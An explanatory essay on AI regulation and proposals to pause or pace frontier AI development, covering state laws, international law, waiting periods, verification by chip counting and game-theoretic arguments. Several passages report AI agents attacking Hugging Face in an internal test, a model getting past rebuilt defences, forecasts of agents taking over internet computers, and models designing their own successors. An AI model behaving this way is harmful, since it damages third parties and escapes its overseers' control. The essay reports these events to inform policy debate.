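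Article 16(4) goes further than the EU's Act in one respect, by requiring each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI if it considers them incompatible with the convention's three values. But the state judges for itself whether a use is incompatible, and it can decide that no moratorium or ban is needed. The article also covers uses of AI rather than the training of more capable models. Its main practical value is that citizens can ask their government whether it has made the assessment and what it concluded.

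### American states, the White House and China

California nearly passed a more precautionary law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the feared disasters "speculative fiction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

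The law he signed a year later, SB 53, relies on openness instead. Large developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a developer makes a major change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, but it would have to explain why. The law sets no minimum standard for safety, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

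New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. To address a narrower danger, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI since August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Lawmakers there only had to decide whether a machine should treat people in distress without a professional, not how dangerous AI is in general.

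The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Independent audits would fill a gap, but no court can enforce the accord, so a company could ignore audit conclusions it disliked.

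China requires some evidence before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Much of this precaution protects political control rather than the public's ability to correct a mistake. Newer Chinese rules for services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that companies were withdrawing features in advance, which suggests that a credible deadline can change products before regulators enforce the rules.

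| Law or agreement | What triggers it | Who supplies the evidence | Who can stop the activity | When people review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, bans | A prohibited practice | Authorities, though providers need adequate safeguards under the new bans | National authorities or the AI Office | The Commission reviews the list every year |
| EU, high-risk duties | A listed use or product | The provider, usually by self-assessment | Supervisors can halt the system, and authorities can order its withdrawal | Continuous monitoring, and a new assessment after major changes |
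| EU, systemic-risk models | Computing power used in training, or a decision by the Commission | The developer | The Commission | Throughout the model's life |
| Council of Europe convention | A use that a state considers incompatible with its values | Each state decides | The state | Repeatedly, as the state reassesses the risks |
| California, SB 53 | Computing power used in training, with more duties for large companies | The developer | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines | The developer reviews its framework every year |
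| Illinois, therapy ban | AI that provides therapy | The state must show a violation | The state regulator, through fines | No fixed date |
| White House accord | A company's signature | The company and its auditor | The company | No enforceable date |
| China, generative AI rules | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider | Regulators | When registered details change |

The laws usually make the company supply the evidence, but they differ much more on what happens if that evidence is poor. In California, a model may stay on sale even after the public learns that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, whereas in the EU the European Commission can order a recall. None of the Western laws in the table requires an official to approve a frontier model before its release.

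### Do states already have a duty to do more?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They note that many experts take this risk seriously, although nobody can estimate it reliably. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and covers threats of this kind, so uncertainty doesn't excuse states from acting. They also connect this obligation to the right to life, which gives human rights courts and committees a way to examine what a state has done.

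Good legal authority supports reading precaution as a duty rather than mere permission, at least in environmental cases. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the due diligence that states owe when they sponsor a mining company. Those states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the evidence is insufficient. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights used the principle when it found that Romania had failed to properly assess an industrial hazard and inform the public. In a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the Law of the Sea tribunal concluded that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks.

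All three cases concerned pollution, but the argument works only if the principle applies well beyond that. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a trade agreement that allows provisional health measures, and a European court that extended the principle to health and consumer safety. They add that environmental law was meant to protect people in the first place. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, for example, connects the human environment with the right to life.

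This evidence shows that states can agree to apply precaution outside environmental policy, but not that they must do so where they haven't agreed. A treaty on chemicals binds the states that joined it, and a ruling on EU law binds the EU. A rule's purpose doesn't settle its scope either, since speed limits also exist to protect lives but don't apply to aircraft.

Druzin and colleagues themselves cite several of the contrary authorities. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle, even for the environment. The 2011 seabed opinion mentioned only a "trend" towards making it part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider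 them binding. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst supports a strong duty of precaution, but he concluded in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment under general international law. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, argued in the 1998 case that precaution was an "approach" and not a binding principle.

The claim that the precautionary principle is general law beyond the environment is therefore better understood as a proposal than as a description of existing law. There is even less support for requiring AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them. Druzin and colleagues concede this, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills.

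Their argument would be stronger if it relied mainly on the right to life. States that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A threat may be foreseeable if its mechanism is partly understood and there is some experimental evidence for it, even if nobody can calculate its probability. This duty does not depend on whether precaution is a general principle, although no court has yet applied the duty to extinction from AI.

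Druzin and colleagues also argue that no legitimate aim could make human extinction proportionate. That is true, but governments must decide how to respond to a risk of extinction, so a court would still have to consider how serious the risk is, how much a measure would reduce it and what burden the measure would impose. Even if the court accepted a duty under the right to life, it would probably require the state to investigate the danger, supervise AI developers and cooperate with other states, but let the government choose between monitoring, licensing and a moratorium.

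## Should frontier AI development as a whole be slowed or paused?

No law now in force limits how fast developers may build more capable models. Many people, including some who build the models, think one should. They disagree about what should stop, for how long, who should have the authority to stop it, and what would let the work resume.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause.

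Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance which thresholds matter, so a lab might cross one without noticing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is narrower. Its signatories would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, which they describe as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. The public could therefore refuse a system even if scientists considered it safe.

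In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry 20 years in prison.

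*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' announcement as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, describes a ban on any AI that outperforms people in most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. The second criterion is difficult to apply because a developer might discover such destructive abilities only by testing a finished system, after it had already broken the law. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that might be too late.

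### Proposals to slow down without stopping

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It did not ask anyone to stop. In the terms of the two-period example, the signatories wanted to invest in the option to slow down later.

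The signatories disagreed about whether to use deliberate pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, and went further that September by proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

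In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to support this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five elements: risk assessments before training or internal use; independent tests, with government power to block a model; embedded evaluators; a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor; and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing.

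| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who stops it | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or else governments | Audited safety rules |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | Indefinitely | Governments | No fixed condition |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
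| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence | Permanently | The federal government | Only a change in the law |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Other advanced development | Until rules exist | The federal government | New rules, followed by approval of each deployment |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Governments, if they later choose to | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September | Unchecked progress above an agreed rate | Not specified | Companies, with government support | Time to add safeguards, confirmed by evaluators |
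| Amodei, November | A new model's work on its successor | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it | A legal limit | The end of the waiting period |
| Amodei, November | Training or release without matching safeguards | Until the safeguards exist | A regulator | Evidence that the safeguards are adequate |

The 2023 letter shifts the burden of proof to developers. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident" about the effects, under rules that make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use that standard to protect the accused, whereas the letter uses it to restrict developers. If nobody could have met the standard within six months, the same reasoning would have required a longer pause.

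The Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Sanders and Casar do the same for advanced AI, which would need approval, but they would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever evidence a developer offered. Amodei's November proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards match a model's abilities, but his waiting period would apply however good the evidence of safety was. The July statement does not shift the burden of proof.

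### Why slow down now?

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on safety.

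One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behave as badly but are more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast. The weaker claim, that safeguards are lagging behind and developers need more time, has better support. OpenAI spent two months rebuilding its defences after the attack, and a model still got past them.

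The other reason, which he puts first, is that AI increasingly helps build AI. The end point, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, is a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that "we are not there yet" and that this may never happen, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Amodei wrote in a September essay that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's own contribution. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reports that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. Both can be true if the speed-up was large but less than twofold, or too recent to count as sustained. Outsiders should rely more on the system card, because Amodei's essay gives no figure for the speed-up.

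A doubling is hard to achieve because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose the steps in a research project follow one another, and AI does a share f of the work k times as fast as people would. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes 30% of research time and AI makes it five times as fast, research overall speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.3. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only about 1.4, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers and interpret results. This is why Claude can write more than 80% of Anthropic's new code without doubling the company's progress.

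The lack of a doubling is only mildly reassuring. By the same formula, if AI did 90% of all the work ten times as fast, the factor would jump to about 5.3. The gains stay small until people are no longer the bottleneck. A government that waited for a sustained doubling before preparing to respond might have little time left.

### What would a waiting period do?

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic has begun with a shorter period of 14 days, during which it may use any new model that advances the frontier for safety work but not for research on future models.

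The effect depends on how quickly one generation of models can produce the next. The table is based on the assumption that each generation needs the help of the one before, so the waiting period adds to the development time.

| Time to develop a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
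| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes, so it prevents the extreme case of a new generation every week. But an industry producing two generations a year could still nearly double its pace, and the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation may be.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes a similar criticism. Common Dreams reports that he thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the waits are too short. Safety thresholds that regulators could enforce would do more, but they depend on tests that can detect the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that such tests exist. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but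 now with a stamp of approval".

### Why one company's restraint is not enough

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

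In a simple example, two companies can each race or pace themselves. If both pace, each earns 6. A company that races alone takes 4 from its rival. But each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, and that added risk lowers each company's expected earnings by 3.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

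A does better by racing whether B paces (7 instead of 6) or races (0 instead of −1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.

When one company holds back, the two companies' combined payoff rises from 0 to 6, but that company ends up worse off and its rival gets all the gains. A coordinated limit raises the total to 12 and leaves both better off, so people who doubt that a single company could sustain a long pause may still support a pause for everyone.

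A company gains only 1 by racing, so a modest penalty would change its choice. If inspectors catch a violation with probability d and the fine is F, the expected fine outweighs the gain from racing once dF is greater than 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all violations, and a fine of 20 is enough if they catch more than one in 20. Weaker verification therefore requires heavier fines, and no fine works if inspectors never catch a violation.

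The dilemma also depends on what the companies believe. If a company thought that its own racing would cost it 5 instead of 3, racing alone would yield 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, and it would slow down whatever its rival did. Companies that keep racing while warning of catastrophe may expect the loss to fall mostly on others, or believe their rivals would cause the disaster anyway.

Amodei thinks restraint can also bring rewards, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the example, a reward greater than 1 would make pacing the better choice. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators shortly after Anthropic did. But letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model while competitors sell theirs,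 so OpenAI's promise doesn't show that rivals would copy a long pause.

### How could anyone verify a halt?

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many specialised chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

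An inspectorate could start by comparing the number of advanced chips manufacturers have sold with the number it finds in registered data centres. It could use electricity records and satellite images to look for unregistered sites. Missing chips would be a reason to investigate, even before anyone had found a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model. They could require operators to keep detailed logs, then repeat the computations from randomly chosen entries to see whether the results match. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). These checks would not reveal chips missing from the logs, so inspectors would also need to count the chips.

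Any limit on computing power would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. As the limit fell, inspectors would have to watch more sites, including some that do unrelated science. A one-year pause is therefore much easier to police than a twenty-year pause.

Amodei's waiting period is harder to verify than the pause proposed in 2023. An inspector can tell from power use whether thousands of chips are training a model, but not whether a finished model is helping to design the next one. Exempting safety work makes verification even harder, because the same improvement to a training method may make a model both more obedient and more capable. Embedded evaluators would have to read the code and ask the researchers what it is for.

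Evaluators' access to AI companies is already disputed. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. That is understandable in a competitive industry, but if companies won't show their research to a trusted American organisation, it will be much harder to agree on inspections with China.

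### What would be lost?

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Delaying AI would also harm people, although nobody can identify them in advance. A pause on training would still leave people with existing models, and the 2023 letter proposed an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy those models and adapt to them.

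Suppose more capable models would save a million lives a year, and a six-month pause would delay this benefit by six months. The pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths that the models would have prevented. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the threshold formula favors the pause if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 500,000 in eight billion, or one in 16,000.

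On the same assumptions, a twenty-year halt would lead to 20 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Skilled forecasters put the total chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who accepts their estimate could support the six-month pause if it removed about 2% of that risk, but should support the twenty-year halt only if it removed about two thirds. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays, provided they reduced the risk.

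A pause could increase the danger if a burst of progress followed it. Suppose developers normally release a model every six months, each trained with twice as much computation as the last. If they stop for a year but keep buying chips, they can resume with a model that uses four times as much computation as the one before the pause. They will have skipped the model in between, and they might have learned about the danger from its smaller failures.

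Regulators could prevent a burst of development after a pause by letting developers resume in steps, so that they train the skipped model first. They could also limit the growth of computing power used for new models instead of stopping it. The 2023 letter cites an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to such a limit. A steady limit causes no burst because developers are not waiting for it to end. However, new research ideas would still accumulate during a pause, and inspectors cannot count them.

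### China and the cost of falling behind

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the news-reposting site Freedom Bunker, reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, the United States could slow down by a few months without losing its lead, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

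He also wants to protect the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions his support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and for measures against copying American models. If Chinese developers depend on American chips or learn from American models, slower progress in the United States would slow them too, and a pause would shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause.

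But the measures that make a slowdown safer for the United States also make China less willing to join. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global decisions about the technology. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse a deal that required them to accept inspections and a permanent second place. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to some chips or an equal part in running the inspections.

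### Who gains from a limit?

When leading companies agree to slow down together, they may be protecting the public or forming a cartel. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials in charge of the off switch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

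Critics can find better evidence in Anthropic's lobbying than in its motives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, so outsiders can compare that promise with Anthropic's lobbying.

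A commercial interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. Amodei's waiting period would mostly restrict the leading companies, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, and followers could use the time to catch up. But large companies can more easily afford audits and legal advice. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers and charging the largest ones for the inspectors. They can also set the limits without the companies' involvement. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and he wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws.

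### Opponents of precaution

Some critics reject the precautionary principle altogether. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative. He values the freedom to innovate so highly that he puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under his principle, they must rely on the best available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, choose measures in proportion to the danger, and reconsider their decisions later in case conditions have changed.

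Much of More's rule resembles the European Commission's version of precaution. The main difference is that when the evidence is inconclusive, More would let the developer proceed, while a defender of precaution might not. His rule lets people learn from use, which is an advantage when they can repair the harm, but it is much riskier where the first serious mistake could be permanent.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. He thinks people should be free to experiment by default, and that society can usually deal with problems as they arise, through courts, competition and changing habits. He argues that a government that plans around the worst outcomes will prevent the best ones. His favourite example is the early internet, where nobody needed official permission to open an online shop. But Thierer accepts stricter rules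 when there is a strong case that the harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and Amodei therefore disagree largely about whether AI belongs in that category.

AEI would regulate AI by its uses, such as medicine or lending, instead of restricting general-purpose models. A hospital regulator knows more about misdiagnosis than an AI agency would, and harmless uses of the same model would not be subject to needless rules. But no regulator of a particular use would have been responsible for the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

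Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, however quickly the models improve. This would give people time to adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on who may build or use powerful models.

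They give two main reasons. The first is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, the same persuasive email could be an advertisement or part of a fraud, so the recipient's spam filter may do more good than a restriction on the model that wrote it. The second is that if governments allow only a few companies to hold powerful AI, a failure or abuse of power at one of them affects everyone, and fewer outsiders have the tools to defend themselves.

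The Hugging Face attack partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The victim noticed the intrusion before the developer did, and better defences would have helped against any attacker. But slow adoption gave no protection, since the agents caused harm before customers could use the most capable of them. Resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals and power companies can't replace their software in a few weeks, so slower frontier development would give them longer to prepare. Their argument is stronger against a permanent concentration of AI in a few hands than against a temporary limit that applies to everyone.

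The evidence favours preparing for a coordinated slowdown over starting an indefinite halt now. Counting chips, placing inspectors in companies and agreeing on what would trigger a slowdown would be a small burden compared with stopping development, and would be useful even if nobody ordered a pause. A short limit on training, or on using AI to develop its successors, needs stronger evidence, but the recent incidents provide some. A worldwide halt lasting decades would need much more evidence, both that the danger is severe and that governments could enforce the halt for that long. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will reasonably require less evidence for each of these measures.

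### What governments had done by December 2026

The US and Chinese governments both rejected the September call to slow down. President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would obstruct global cooperation (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). A week later, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

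The two governments nevertheless began to talk. In late September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, and to a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel is a modest precaution, but it could help each side recognise a runaway system before mistaking it for an attack by the other.

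On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026)). He met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the same day, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

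Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had resisted regulation, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. The military understanding concerns supervisors who use AI systems, not the companies that build them, so it would not slow development even if both armies kept to it.

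The bill from Sanders and Casar faced long odds in Congress when they introduced it. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers expected to return to AI regulation when the new Congress met in January 2027. At the start of December, neither the United States nor China had adopted a pause, a waiting period or any other limit on the pace of frontier development.
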